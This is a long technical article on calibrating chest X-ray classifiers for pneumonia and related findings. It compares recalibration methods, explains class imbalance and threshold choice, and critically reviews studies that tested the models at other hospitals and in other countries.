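Recalibration adjusts a trained network's output scores without changing the network itself. A developer uses labelled X-rays that were not used to train the network to fit a function that converts each score into a probability, then tests the result on a third, separate set. In the studies below, all three sets usually come from one dataset. This is the easiest case, because the scanners, patient population and labelling method stay the same. Success in this case does not guarantee success on X-rays from another source. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), corrections fitted on X-rays from Stanford gave no consistent improvement on X-rays from Boston.

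### Four ways to convert a score

The simplest method, an intercept correction, adds one number to the logit of every score:

new logit = logit(s) + a

Here *a* is the calibration intercept, which makes the corrected scores add up to the observed number of positive cases. If a known class weight is the only cause of miscalibration, the formula from Caplin and colleagues gives the value of *a* without new cases (about −4.6 for the pneumonia-only CheXNet).

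Temperature scaling divides the logit by one fitted number, the temperature T:

new logit = logit(s) / T

Temperature scaling divides each logit by a temperature T, chosen to minimise cross-entropy loss on the labelled images. A temperature above 1 draws all scores towards 0.5, and a temperature below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. The method suits a network that is overconfident because of overfitting, but not one trained with class weights, because a score of 0.5 has a logit of zero and stays at 0.5 at any temperature. On the pneumonia-only CheXNet, that score should become about 1%.

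Platt scaling fits both a slope and an intercept:

new logit = a + b × logit(s)

This is the logistic regression that measures the calibration slope, but here the developer uses the fitted values to correct the scores. Temperature scaling is the special case with no intercept (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026).

For the 100 invented patients in the first section, the regression gives a = −0.645 and b = 0.511. A score of 0.90 then changes as follows:

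1. Its logit is ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.197.
2. The corrected logit is −0.645 + 0.511 × 2.197 = 0.478.
3. The corrected probability is 1 / (1 + e^−0.478) = 0.62.

The observed frequency among these patients was 0.60, so the model's 90% has become a much more accurate 62%.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the risk of pneumonia never falls as the score rises. The algorithm sorts the patients by score. Whenever a group has a lower observed frequency of pneumonia than the group just below it, the algorithm merges the two, and it repeats this until no such pair remains. The result is a step function that gives all patients in the same final group the same probability.

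The table applies all four methods to the 100 patients, of whom 23 have pneumonia.

| Method | Score of 0.05 becomes | 0.40 becomes | 0.90 becomes | Expected cases | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 26.5 | 0.095 |
| Intercept (a = −0.36) | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 23.0 | 0.079 |
| Temperature (T = 1.56) | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 30.8 | 0.078 |
| Platt | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 23.0 | 0.010 |
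| Isotonic | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 23.0 | 0 |

The intercept correction makes the expected number of cases match the actual number, but it further reduces the lowest score, which was already too low. Temperature scaling improves the two extreme scores but worsens the middle one and moves the expected number of cases further from the actual number. Platt scaling removes most of the error because the scores for these patients need to be both shifted and rescaled. Isotonic regression appears perfect only because it was fitted to the observed frequencies of the same patients used to test it in the table.

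Intercept correction and temperature scaling cannot change the order of patients by predicted probability, and neither can Platt scaling if its slope b is positive. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two patients, but it creates ties, which can change the AUROC slightly.

### How many labelled cases the fit needs

When a disease is rare, the precision of recalibration depends mainly on the number of positive cases. For an intercept correction, the standard error of the intercept a is at best about 1 / √k, where k is the number of positive cases. The corrected odds can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction with 25 positives, and by a factor of 1.2 with 100. Getting 100 positives from ChestX-ray14 takes more than 8,000 X-rays.

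Platt scaling estimates two numbers, so it needs more cases than a method that estimates one to reach the same precision. In the worked example, with 23 positives, the 95% confidence interval around the corrected value of 62% runs from 39% to 80%. Ten times as many patients would narrow it to between 55% and 68%.

Recalibrating on too few cases can make calibration worse. *Machine Learning Classification of Cryopathy Syndromes* (2026), which covers cold-related disorders rather than X-rays, reports Platt scaling results for 14 diagnoses. The ECE fell from 0.140 to 0.004 for the most common diagnosis, which had 144 cases, but rose for ten of the others, each with 38 cases or fewer.

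Isotonic regression needs the most data because it estimates a separate frequency for every step. If the highest-scoring patient in the calibration set has pneumonia, the top step becomes 100%. *Deep learning model calibration for improving performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification* (Rajaraman, Ganesan and Antani, 2022) left the method out of its comparison because it had overfitted in pilot tests.

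They tried two other alternatives. Beta calibration fits three numbers and can bend the two ends of the scale by different amounts:

new logit = c + a × ln(s) − b × ln(1 − s)

If a and b are equal, this reduces to Platt scaling on the logit. Spline calibration fits a smooth curve with a penalty that limits how closely it follows chance fluctuations.

The fit also needs accurate labels. Random label errors make the network look wrong more often than it is, so the fitted temperature is too high and the scores end up too close to 0.5. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes a version of temperature scaling for labels with random errors and tests it on several medical datasets, including ChestX-ray14. Systematic errors, such as those in labels extracted from radiology reports, are harder to correct because the fit carries them over into the probabilities.

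### Recalibration and the operating threshold

Rajaraman and colleagues tested whether recalibration also improves yes-or-no decisions. Their X-ray task was detecting tuberculosis in images from one hospital in Shenzhen. They trained a network on 226 normal X-rays and varied the number of tuberculosis X-rays, while the test set always held 100 of each. They compared F1 at the default threshold of 0.5 with F1 at the threshold that maximised it on the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. The table shows the recalibration method with the lowest ECE in each case.

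| Tuberculosis X-rays in training | ECE before and after | F1 at 0.5, before and after | F1 at tuned threshold, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.324, 0.079 | undefined, 0.564 | 0.704, 0.710 |
| 136 | 0.098, 0.045 | 0.809, 0.804 | 0.823, 0.829 |
| 226 | 0.138, 0.046 | 0.805, 0.808 | 0.811, 0.811 |

When the training set included only 45 tuberculosis X-rays, the network scored every tuberculosis case in the test set below 0.5 and so missed them all. It detected many of them after recalibration, and more when the threshold was lowered to 0.16 without recalibration. Rajaraman and colleagues conclude that recalibration significantly improves performance at 0.5 but not at the tuned threshold. For the X-rays in the table, however, they mark the improvement at 0.5 as significant only at the greatest class imbalance.

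The experiment is limited evidence of how much recalibration helps. In the most imbalanced training set, 17% of the images showed tuberculosis, compared with 50% in the test set, so part of the error that recalibration removed came from the change in prevalence. The paper also does not state which images were used to fit the recalibration. If they included the test images, the ECEs after recalibration are too low.

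The result at the tuned threshold follows if the recalibration function g always rises with the score. Flagging every image with a corrected probability of at least t selects the same images as flagging every image with a raw score of at least g⁻¹(t), the raw score that g converts to t. Every threshold on the corrected probabilities therefore has an equivalent threshold on the raw scores, so recalibration cannot improve the best available sensitivity, precision or F1.

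Recalibration is still useful because it lets the threshold be read as a probability of pneumonia. Suppose doctors consider a missed pneumonia nine times as bad as a false alarm. Flagging a patient is then worthwhile when the probability of pneumonia is at least 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. With calibrated scores, the hospital can set the threshold to 0.10 without searching for the best raw score. If its doctors later reassess the relative harms, it can change the threshold without a new tuning study. A doctor can also combine a calibrated probability with other evidence about the patient, which is impossible with a raw score of unknown meaning.

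### How rare findings distort the measures

Calibration studies of chest X-ray models were uncommon until recently. Mosquera, Ferrer and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers*, reviewed 68 papers from 2019 and 2020, excluding work on COVID-19. AUROC was the main measure in 57 of them, and about 90% reported no measure that calibration affects. In 54 papers, the less common class made up under a third of the test images. Only nine of those 54 considered calibration or the model's uncertainty.

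A low calibration error can mean little for a rare finding. At a prevalence of 1.2%, a program that gives every X-ray a score of 0 has an ECE and a Brier score of 0.012, although it never detects a case. Any published ECE for a rare finding therefore needs to be compared with the finding's prevalence, which is the ECE of this always-zero program.

Mosquera and colleagues propose a balanced Brier score, which is the sum of the Brier scores calculated separately for images with and without the finding. They trained a DenseNet-121 with an unweighted loss on ChestX-ray14 and on CheXpert. For the rare findings, the Brier score was much worse on the positive images than on the negative ones, a difference that was not visible in the ordinary Brier score.

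The balanced score shows how poor the always-zero program is by giving it a 1, the same as a program that always outputs 1. But it is a poor measure of calibration. When a disease is rare and hard to see, even a perfectly calibrated model must give most true cases a low probability, and each of them adds a large error to the positive half. The balanced score can also be better for wrong probabilities than for correct ones. At a prevalence of 1.2%, a program that gives everyone the correct average risk of 0.012 scores 0.98, while one that gives everyone 0.5 gets a better (lower) score of 0.50. Weighting the two halves equally favours overestimates, as the class weights in CheXNet's training do.

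A more reliable check is to report the calibration error alongside a Brier score scaled against a prevalence-only model. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) reports both, and uses bins with equal numbers of images because X-ray scores tend to cluster near zero.

On at least one recent benchmark, a program that always predicts zero would have scored better than the trained networks. In *MultiCaRe-Thorax*, Abu Jassar, Almalkawi and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise 16 findings on X-rays from published case reports. The mean ECE ranged from 0.078 to 0.095, which they call "reasonable calibration". Their counts of positive test images imply an average prevalence of about 4.9%, so the always-zero program would have had a mean ECE and a Brier score of about 0.049. The networks' Brier scores ranged from 0.080 to 0.092.

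A likely cause is the way they balanced the training data. They added noisy copies of positive images until every finding had about 449. Congenital heart disease started with only 17 positive images. It appeared in 8 test images, about 0.5% of the total, and its ECE was between 0.109 and 0.121. They give no separate ECE for pneumonia, which was one of the more common findings.

### Changes to training

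Some methods try to prevent miscalibration during training, so that there is less to correct afterwards.

Label smoothing moves the training targets slightly away from 1 for positive images and 0 for negative ones. With two classes and a smoothing parameter of 0.1, the targets become 0.95 and 0.05. Pushing scores all the way to 0 or 1 then no longer lowers the training loss, which counteracts overfitting. But if the network fits the new targets perfectly, its score for patients with a true risk p is 0.05 + 0.9 × p. A risk of 1.2% becomes a score of 6.1%, about five times the true risk.

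Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy loss of each image by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. With the common choice of γ = 2, an image with q = 0.9 gets a hundredth of its usual weight, so training concentrates on difficult images. This also draws scores towards 0.5. For a group of patients with a true risk of 1.2%, the score that minimises the focal loss is about 16%, and for a true risk of 90% it is about 69%. Focal loss can therefore offset the overconfidence of an overfitted network, but it adds a large error when the disease is rare.

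A third option is to use soft targets for images with uncertain labels. Arora, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Convolutional Neural Network for Identifying Bilateral Opacities on Chest X-rays*, studied 7,800 X-rays of patients with sepsis in intensive care at Emory University Hospital. Three physicians labelled pale areas in both lungs as present, absent or equivocal, and 23% of the images ended up as equivocal. The network had one output per label. For an equivocal image, the targets were 0.5 for "present", 0.5 for "absent" and 1 for "equivocal". These targets add up to 2, but the network's probabilities must add up to 1, so the loss is lowest when the outputs are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50.

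Arora and colleagues measured the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any of ten bins. On held-out patients from the same hospital, it was 0.408 with ordinary cross-entropy, 0.240 with focal loss and 0.150 with the soft targets. The ranking is plausible, but this measure depends on a single bin, which may contain few images, and they give no confidence intervals for it. The finding they classified was present in 54% of the images, so the result provides little evidence about a label as rare as pneumonia in ChestX-ray14.

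Huang and Razavian (2026), in *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models*, tested label smoothing on pneumonia detection. They took five large vision transformers, each pretrained differently, and trained only a new final layer on each to separate normal X-rays from pneumonia. Although they tried four smoothing parameters and reported the best result, label smoothing gave a higher ECE than ordinary training for three of the five models. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of all five.

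### Ensembles and foundation models

An ensemble averages the scores of several networks. If each network is overconfident about different images, the average is less extreme than the individual scores and often better calibrated. Averaging does not remove errors that all the networks share, such as the shift from a class weight. It can also improve calibration while making the ranking worse. In the benchmark by Abu Jassar and colleagues, combining a DenseNet-121 with a second network gave a mean ECE of 0.078, compared with 0.083 and 0.095 for the individual networks, but the mean AUROC was 0.660, compared with 0.682 and 0.669.

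Laksara and Thayasivam (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, built an ensemble of nine networks, most based on CheXNet's design, and tested it on ChestX-ray14. They describe its calibration as excellent, with a mean ECE of 0.073 over the fourteen findings. For pneumonia, the ECE was 0.071, the Brier score 0.018 and the AUROC 0.719. If the pneumonia label was as rare in their test images as in the whole dataset, a program that always predicts zero probability would have had a better ECE and Brier score, both 0.012.

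Their other figures suggest that the typical score was several times too high. The average entropy of the pneumonia predictions, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at a score of 0.5, was 0.278, which is what a score of about 0.08 would produce. Six of the nine networks were trained with focal loss, which causes this kind of error.

Laksara and Thayasivam chose the ensemble after a failed trial of Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off and averages the results. They report that the ensemble reduced the ECE from 0.759 to 0.073, but the first figure cannot be right. An ECE cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score for the same predictions, and the Brier score in that trial was 0.063, so the ECE was at most about 0.25. The size of the improvement is therefore unknown.

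*Is a CNN-Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model* (Seelaboyina and Khan, November 2026) is the most informative comparison of old and new models. It compares five networks pretrained on everyday photographs with EVA-X-S, a foundation model pretrained on about 520,000 unlabelled chest X-rays. Seelaboyina and Khan trained all six on ChestX-ray14 twice, once with a focal loss that also gave extra weight to positive images and once with plain cross-entropy. The test set held 25,596 images of patients not in the training set. The ECEs and AUROCs below are averages over fourteen findings.

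| Model | ECE, weighted focal loss | ECE, plain cross-entropy | AUROC, weighted focal loss | AUROC, plain cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.390 | 0.014 | 0.808 | 0.805 |
| Swin-B (a vision transformer) | 0.376 | 0.024 | 0.792 | 0.802 |
| EVA-X-S | 0.378 | 0.012 | 0.798 | 0.828 |
| Average of the five older-style networks | 0.397 | 0.013 | 0.814 | 0.817 |

The choice of loss affected calibration far more than the choice of model. With the weighted focal loss, the foundation model was almost as badly calibrated as DenseNet-121, the design behind CheXNet. With plain cross-entropy, both had an ECE close to 0.01. A program that always predicted zero would have had a mean ECE of about 0.076 on these test images, so the figures near 0.01 reflect a real improvement. Seelaboyina and Khan attribute the miscalibration to the class weights. The two training recipes also differed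 in other settings, but an ECE near 0.4 is about what the class-weight formula gives for networks that have limited ability to tell the findings apart.

Seelaboyina and Khan applied Platt scaling separately to each finding in each of the five networks, using 8,536 validation images, and then averaged the logits. This lowered the ensemble's ECE from 0.397 to 0.013. More elaborate ways of combining the networks reached 0.010 or 0.011, and Seelaboyina and Khan conclude that the calibration benefit of these methods also came from recalibration.

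*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that recalibrating an ensemble's networks before averaging them can change how patients are ranked, because it changes how strongly each network influences the average. Here it changed AUROC by less than 0.002. Skipping recalibration harmed calibration more. When Seelaboyina and Khan averaged the well-calibrated EVA-X-S with the five class-weighted networks without recalibrating them, the combination had an ECE of 0.330.

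None of these ECEs is specific to pneumonia. The pneumonia label appeared on 555 test images, or 2.2%, so even scoring every image zero for pneumonia would have added less than 0.002 to the average ECE over fourteen findings. The only pneumonia results are for one version of the ensemble, which had an AUROC of 0.704 and a precision of 5% at its chosen threshold. The Platt correction for pneumonia was also fitted to few positive images, only about 80 if the validation set had its proportional share of those outside the test set.

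The best recent evidence on pneumonia alone comes from Huang and Razavian's experiment. Pneumonia made up 23% of their training images, so it is much harder for a model to achieve a low ECE by giving nearly every image a probability close to zero.

| Earlier training of the network | ECE before temperature scaling | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled everyday photographs (ImageNet-21k) | 0.033 | 0.030 |
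| Unlabelled everyday photographs (DINOv2) | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| Images and text from scientific articles (BioMedCLIP) | 0.028 | 0.008 |
| Chest X-rays and their reports (MRM) | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Chest X-rays only (Rad-DINO) | 0.013 | 0.008 |

The two networks previously trained on chest X-rays were the best calibrated before any correction. Huang and Razavian conclude from all their datasets that recalibration does not eliminate the differences between models, but here BioMedCLIP was as well calibrated as Rad-DINO after temperature scaling. The differences are small and reported without confidence intervals. The paper also defines calibration in two ways, once using confidence and once using the probability of the positive label, so it is unclear which kind of ECE the table reports.

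Newer models are not reliably better calibrated. Earlier training on chest X-rays seems to improve calibration for pneumonia slightly, but the choice of training loss can have an effect many times larger. Even the best calibrated model in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, which had the most positive cases, was overconfident.

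## Tests at other hospitals, in other countries and across patient groups

The prevalence formula can adjust a model's scores for a hospital where pneumonia is more or less common, but no formula corrects for unfamiliar images or a different labelling rule. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020) lists different X-ray machines and patients among the changes that can make a trained network fail elsewhere. Researchers can measure the effect of such changes only by testing the model on outside data.

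### A copy of CheXNet at three US hospital systems

Zech and colleagues rebuilt CheXNet using 158,323 frontal X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) hospital, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They set aside 34,257 of these, including all the Indiana images, to test the pneumonia models. They kept the DenseNet-121 design but trained it on nine findings at once with a cross-entropy loss. They mention no class weights, so their scores should not have the large upward shift of the pneumonia-only CheXNet.

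The three groups of patients differed widely. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the patients' average age was 63. The Indiana patients were all outpatients, with an average age of 50. The labels also differed, because the labelling software at Mount Sinai counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than at the other two sites. The prevalence of 34.2% at Mount Sinai, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana, therefore reflects both sicker patients and a wider definition. A hospital that put these figures into the prevalence formula would correct for both at once, but would not learn how many more of its patients had pneumonia.

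The table gives the AUROC for pneumonia.

| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

Models trained at NIH or Mount Sinai were moderately worse at ranking X-rays from the other hospital. The differences in Indiana were not statistically significant, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays had the pneumonia label, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

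Calibration changed much more than ranking. Zech and colleagues drew calibration plots for all twelve pairings of training and test data, and the slopes ranged from 0.047 (trained at Mount Sinai, tested at NIH) to 10.4 (trained at NIH, tested at Mount Sinai). They do not state how they calculated the slope, but it is more likely to be the slope of a straight line through the points of a reliability diagram than the logistic calibration slope. A logistic slope of 10.4 would mean that doubling a patient's predicted odds multiplies the actual odds by about 1,350, which is hard to believe of a model with an AUROC of 0.695.

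If the slopes measure how observed frequency changes with the model's prediction, the change in prevalence alone comes close to reproducing them. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated at a prevalence of 1.2% and moves to a hospital with 34.2%. By Bayes' rule, its predictions of 1% and 5% should now be 30% and 69%. The observed frequency rises by 39 percentage points while the prediction rises by 4, a slope of 9.8. For a move from 34.2% to 1.2%, predictions of 10% and 50% should be 0.3% and 2.3%, a slope of 0.05. Other pairs of predictions would give other slopes because the true curve bends, but the match suggests that the extreme slopes mostly reflect the difference in prevalence and are weak evidence that the network misreads images from another hospital.

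Zech and colleagues found better evidence of a problem with the images when they trained a second network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. One cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough for at least 95% certainty.

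Within Mount Sinai, a network also distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Zech and colleagues later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's files were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the type of scanner is a clue to the diagnosis even within one hospital.

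To test whether a pneumonia model would use such a clue, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai. Every set had an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, but the share of cases from each hospital varied. The second column of the table gives the AUROC for predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone, calculated from each hospital's prevalence.

| Prevalence at NIH and Mount Sinai | AUROC from the hospital alone | AUROC on new patients from both | AUROC in Indiana |
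|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, the model did equally well on new patients from those hospitals and on patients from Indiana. As the difference in pneumonia rates grew, the model's performance improved at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. The experiment clearly shows that the gain did not carry over. It is less certain whether the shortcut made the model worse in Indiana, because the confidence intervals there are wide (0.552 to 0.730 for the last row, 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one).

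This shortcut helps calibration at the training hospitals but harms it anywhere else. A model that recognises the hospital can start from that hospital's prevalence. Zech and colleagues think this is why the model trained on the natural mixture of both hospitals reached an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test set but only 0.733 and 0.805 within each hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861 on the pooled set. At a third hospital, the model does not have the correct prevalence and may use that of whichever training hospital the image resembles. If a model trained on the most unbalanced set relied fully on the hospital cue, it could give two patients with identical lungs odds of pneumonia that differ by a factor of 110.

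Zech and colleagues chose a new threshold for every test set so that the model would catch 95% of the pneumonias. Even with a new threshold, the model from Mount Sinai correctly ruled out pneumonia in only 9% of the Indiana patients without it, compared with 43% at Mount Sinai. The 9% is a rough figure because there were only 39 positive X-rays, so the one or two lowest-scoring patients among them determine the threshold. Hospitals often have to use the supplier's fixed threshold instead. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025), which compares ten models on data from six countries, recommends testing at operating points chosen in advance, on data independent of the model's development.

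### Children in China, Bangladesh and Vietnam

One study of children fixed its threshold in advance. Public datasets contain so few children that models for them depend on a few collections. In AuntMinnie's *Children 'almost invisible' in public imaging datasets*, researchers who reviewed 203 medical imaging datasets warn that models trained on adults do not generalise safely to younger patients. One of the main sources for pneumonia is a children's hospital in Guangzhou, China. An earlier study, *Limited generalizability of deep learning algorithm for pediatric pneumonia classification* (Xin, Li and Yi, 2021), tested a model trained there on X-rays of children aged 1 to 5 from ChestX-ray14, and the model performed poorly.

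In September 2026, Nazim-E-Alam of the American International University-Bangladesh posted a preprint that tested a model developed on X-rays from Guangzhou on X-rays from Bangladesh and Vietnam. The figures below come from a summary of the preprint, *Pediatric CXR Model Ranks Abroad, Frozen Threshold Barely Fires*, by PYCAD, a company that builds medical imaging software. The model was an ensemble of three DenseNet-121 networks that used both the full X-ray and a version focused on the lungs. Nazim-E-Alam developed and tested it on 5,824 images from Guangzhou, and used only Guangzhou images to fit the temperature and choose the threshold. He then ran the unchanged model on 3,257 X-rays from Bangladesh and 1,077 from Vietnam.

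| | Guangzhou | Bangladesh | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.976 | 0.798 | 0.742 |
| Sensitivity at the frozen threshold | 95.1% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Sensitivity at a looser threshold from Guangzhou | not given | 69.0% | 15.9% |

The model had a lower AUROC abroad but still ranked children by likelihood of pneumonia far better than chance. In a clinic, however, it would have missed nearly all the pneumonia cases in Bangladesh and every one in Vietnam.

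Part of the explanation is the threshold, which was 0.9999728. Nazim-E-Alam had chosen the point with the highest specificity that still gave at least 90% sensitivity on Guangzhou images. The model flagged a child only if it predicted odds of pneumonia of at least about 37,000 to 1. Scores this close to 1 barely change even when the logit changes a lot. For example, if a typical child with pneumonia had a logit of 12 in Guangzhou and a different scanner lowered it to 9, the score would fall from 0.999994 to 0.99988. Software that rounds to whole percentages would display both scores as 100%, but only the first is above the threshold.

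The extreme threshold explains only part of the failure, as the third row of the table shows. A looser threshold, also chosen from Guangzhou data but only after the first results were known, recovered most of the sensitivity in Bangladesh but still missed 84% of the children with pneumonia in Vietnam. PYCAD concludes that the extreme threshold made the failure worse but did not cause the shift in the scores.

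A change in prevalence does not explain the failure in Bangladesh either. The published alert rates imply that about 73% of the Bangladeshi X-rays had the pneumonia label. The share in the Guangzhou collection is almost the same, at 4,273 of 5,856 images according to *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (2026), so the prevalence formula would not have changed the scores. The remaining possible explanations are differences in the images, the children or the labels.

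All three are plausible. The same dataset comparison describes another Bangladeshi collection, from rural Sylhet, where staff took the X-rays on portable analogue machines and digitised them afterwards. Labels also vary. The Vietnamese collection, PediCXR, lists pneumonia, bronchopneumonia and pleuropneumonia separately. *From Adults to Children* (2026), a benchmark that tests adult X-ray models on children, merges them into one label. A study that grouped them differently would count different children as having pneumonia.

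Nazim-E-Alam also tested whether the model relied on shortcuts, meaning cues outside the lungs. Its AUROC for pneumonia on Bangladeshi images was 0.798 with the complete image, 0.719 with only the background and 0.667 with only the borders. Much of its remaining ability in Bangladesh could therefore come from something other than the lungs, such as how staff positioned sicker children or cropped their X-rays.

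The scores were also badly calibrated in Bangladesh, with an ECE of 0.258. Giving every child a score of 1 would produce an ECE of about 0.27 at that prevalence, whether the ECE compares probability with disease or confidence with accuracy.

Recalibrating the model with local labels solved part of the problem. Nazim-E-Alam fitted Platt scaling to 163 labelled X-rays from Bangladesh, 5% of the collection, and tested the recalibrated model on the rest. Sensitivity rose to 88.3%, but specificity fell to 47.9%, and the model flagged 78.5% of all the children.

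The loss of specificity was unavoidable at that sensitivity, because Platt scaling does not change how the model ranks patients. If the scores of ill and healthy children both follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.798 and a sensitivity of 88.3% imply a specificity of about 50%, close to the observed value. The hospital could use the 163 labels to set the threshold, but they did not improve the model's ability to recognise pneumonia. Further training of the network's last block on 326 labelled images did not improve it either, and the resulting AUROC was no better than with Platt scaling.

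There were only 14.1 false alarms per 100 X-rays because so few of the children were healthy. In a clinic where 10% of children with an X-ray have pneumonia, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 47 false alarms and 9 correct ones per 100 X-rays, so 16% of the flagged children would have the disease. The share of positive X-rays in pneumonia benchmark collections seldom matches that in a clinic. The Sylhet training set has 42% positives, and *Characterizing Datasets* sampled its three adult training sets so that exactly half the images were positive.

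A second difficulty is the small number of labels. At a prevalence of 73%, only about 44 of the 163 images would come from healthy children, and the specificity depends on those 44. When Nazim-E-Alam repeated the fit with 200 different samples of 163 images, sensitivity recovered each time but specificity varied widely. A site that recalibrates on a single sample cannot know where in that range its specificity falls.

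### Recalibration at one hospital and use at another

Many hospitals have no labelled cases of their own and depend on a correction that the developer fitted elsewhere. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Haoran Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). They trained the models on CheXpert, from Stanford, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, from Boston. They chose these two findings because they are labelled consistently in both datasets. Pneumonia is labelled less consistently, so the results apply to it only by analogy.

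Zhang and colleagues used Stanford images to fit a separate temperature for each network and finding, then applied these temperatures to Boston images without refitting. Each pair of numbers gives the Boston value before and after temperature scaling.

| Network and finding | Temperature | ECE | Brier score | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, pneumothorax | 0.805 | 0.022, 0.028 | 0.049, 0.050 | 0.833, 0.864 |
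| ResNet, effusion | 0.746 | 0.181, 0.181 | 0.182, 0.187 | 0.721, 0.764 |
| DenseNet, pneumothorax | 0.820 | 0.049, 0.046 | 0.057, 0.057 | 0.791, 0.819 |
| DenseNet, effusion | 0.764 | 0.100, 0.105 | 0.159, 0.162 | 0.702, 0.741 |

The ECE barely changed, and its confidence intervals overlap in all four rows. Zhang and colleagues give more weight to the last column, because a mistake made with high confidence can mislead a doctor more than one made with low confidence. They conclude that calibration from the source hospital "does not transfer safely".

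However, the temperatures alone explain the rise in the last column. A temperature below 1 makes every score more extreme without moving any across 0.5, so the network gives the same answers with more confidence. With a temperature of 0.746, a confidence of 0.70 always becomes 0.76. Confidence in the correct answers rose as well, and the same would have happened on new X-rays from Stanford. The four increases are therefore not evidence about the effect of changing hospitals.

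The Brier score is more informative because it improves only if the new probabilities are closer to the outcomes. It was slightly worse in three rows and unchanged in one. The differences are small compared with their confidence intervals, but they provide no evidence that a correction that made the scores more extreme was right for Boston.

The fit was also weak because Zhang and colleagues had only 202 Stanford images for it, and they had already used the same images to pick the best version of each network. The ResNet's AUROC on pneumothorax had a confidence interval of 0.809 to 0.989, which shows how imprecise estimates from 202 images can be. They also counted every uncertain label as positive in training but left uncertain cases out of the Boston test. This could push the scores in Boston too high, and temperature scaling cannot correct a general shift of that kind. The study is good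 evidence that a small correction from another hospital may achieve nothing, but it does not establish that recalibration is dangerous.

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the DenseNet ranked pneumothorax better than the ResNet at Stanford (0.935 against 0.914) but worse in Boston (0.810 against 0.836). Heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the DenseNet highlighted the upper right lung in 15 of 18 confident correct detections and all 8 confident false alarms. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned where a collapsed lung tends to appear at Stanford. The samples are tiny, but such a fault would explain why some healthy patients get high scores that no adjustment to the logit can distinguish from correct ones. Changing the architecture is not a dependable remedy. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* reports that Rafferty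 and Rajan found none that was consistently robust across four public X-ray collections.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models for eight tasks in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, the broadest comparison of calibration methods under such conditions. One task was to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, again with data from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The other tasks used images including mammograms, microscope slides and photographs of animals.

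For a single model, the most reliable method was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the images used for recalibration. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one for every ten ordinary images. On new sources, temperature scaling fitted this way did at least as well as more elaborate methods designed for the purpose. A plausible reason is that a network's predictions on textures can be no better than guesses, so including them raises the fitted temperature and makes all the scores less extreme. This usually helps in an unfamiliar hospital but is unnecessary in a familiar one. The results fit this explanation, since the gain on new sources often came with worse calibration on the original one, including for chest X-rays.

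Changes to the training produced the same trade-off. Before recalibration, label smoothing combined with a penalty on very confident predictions gave the lowest ECE on new sources for seven of the eight tasks. After recalibration, no special training loss was consistently better than ordinary cross-entropy.

Models built on foundation models were better calibrated on new sources than models trained from scratch, whatever the recalibration method. This does not establish that a foundation model would be better calibrated than CheXNet, which had already learned from everyday photographs before it was trained on X-rays. Ensembles also improved calibration, most of all when Roschewitz and colleagues recalibrated each network before averaging, but the texture photographs often made the calibration of ensembles worse.

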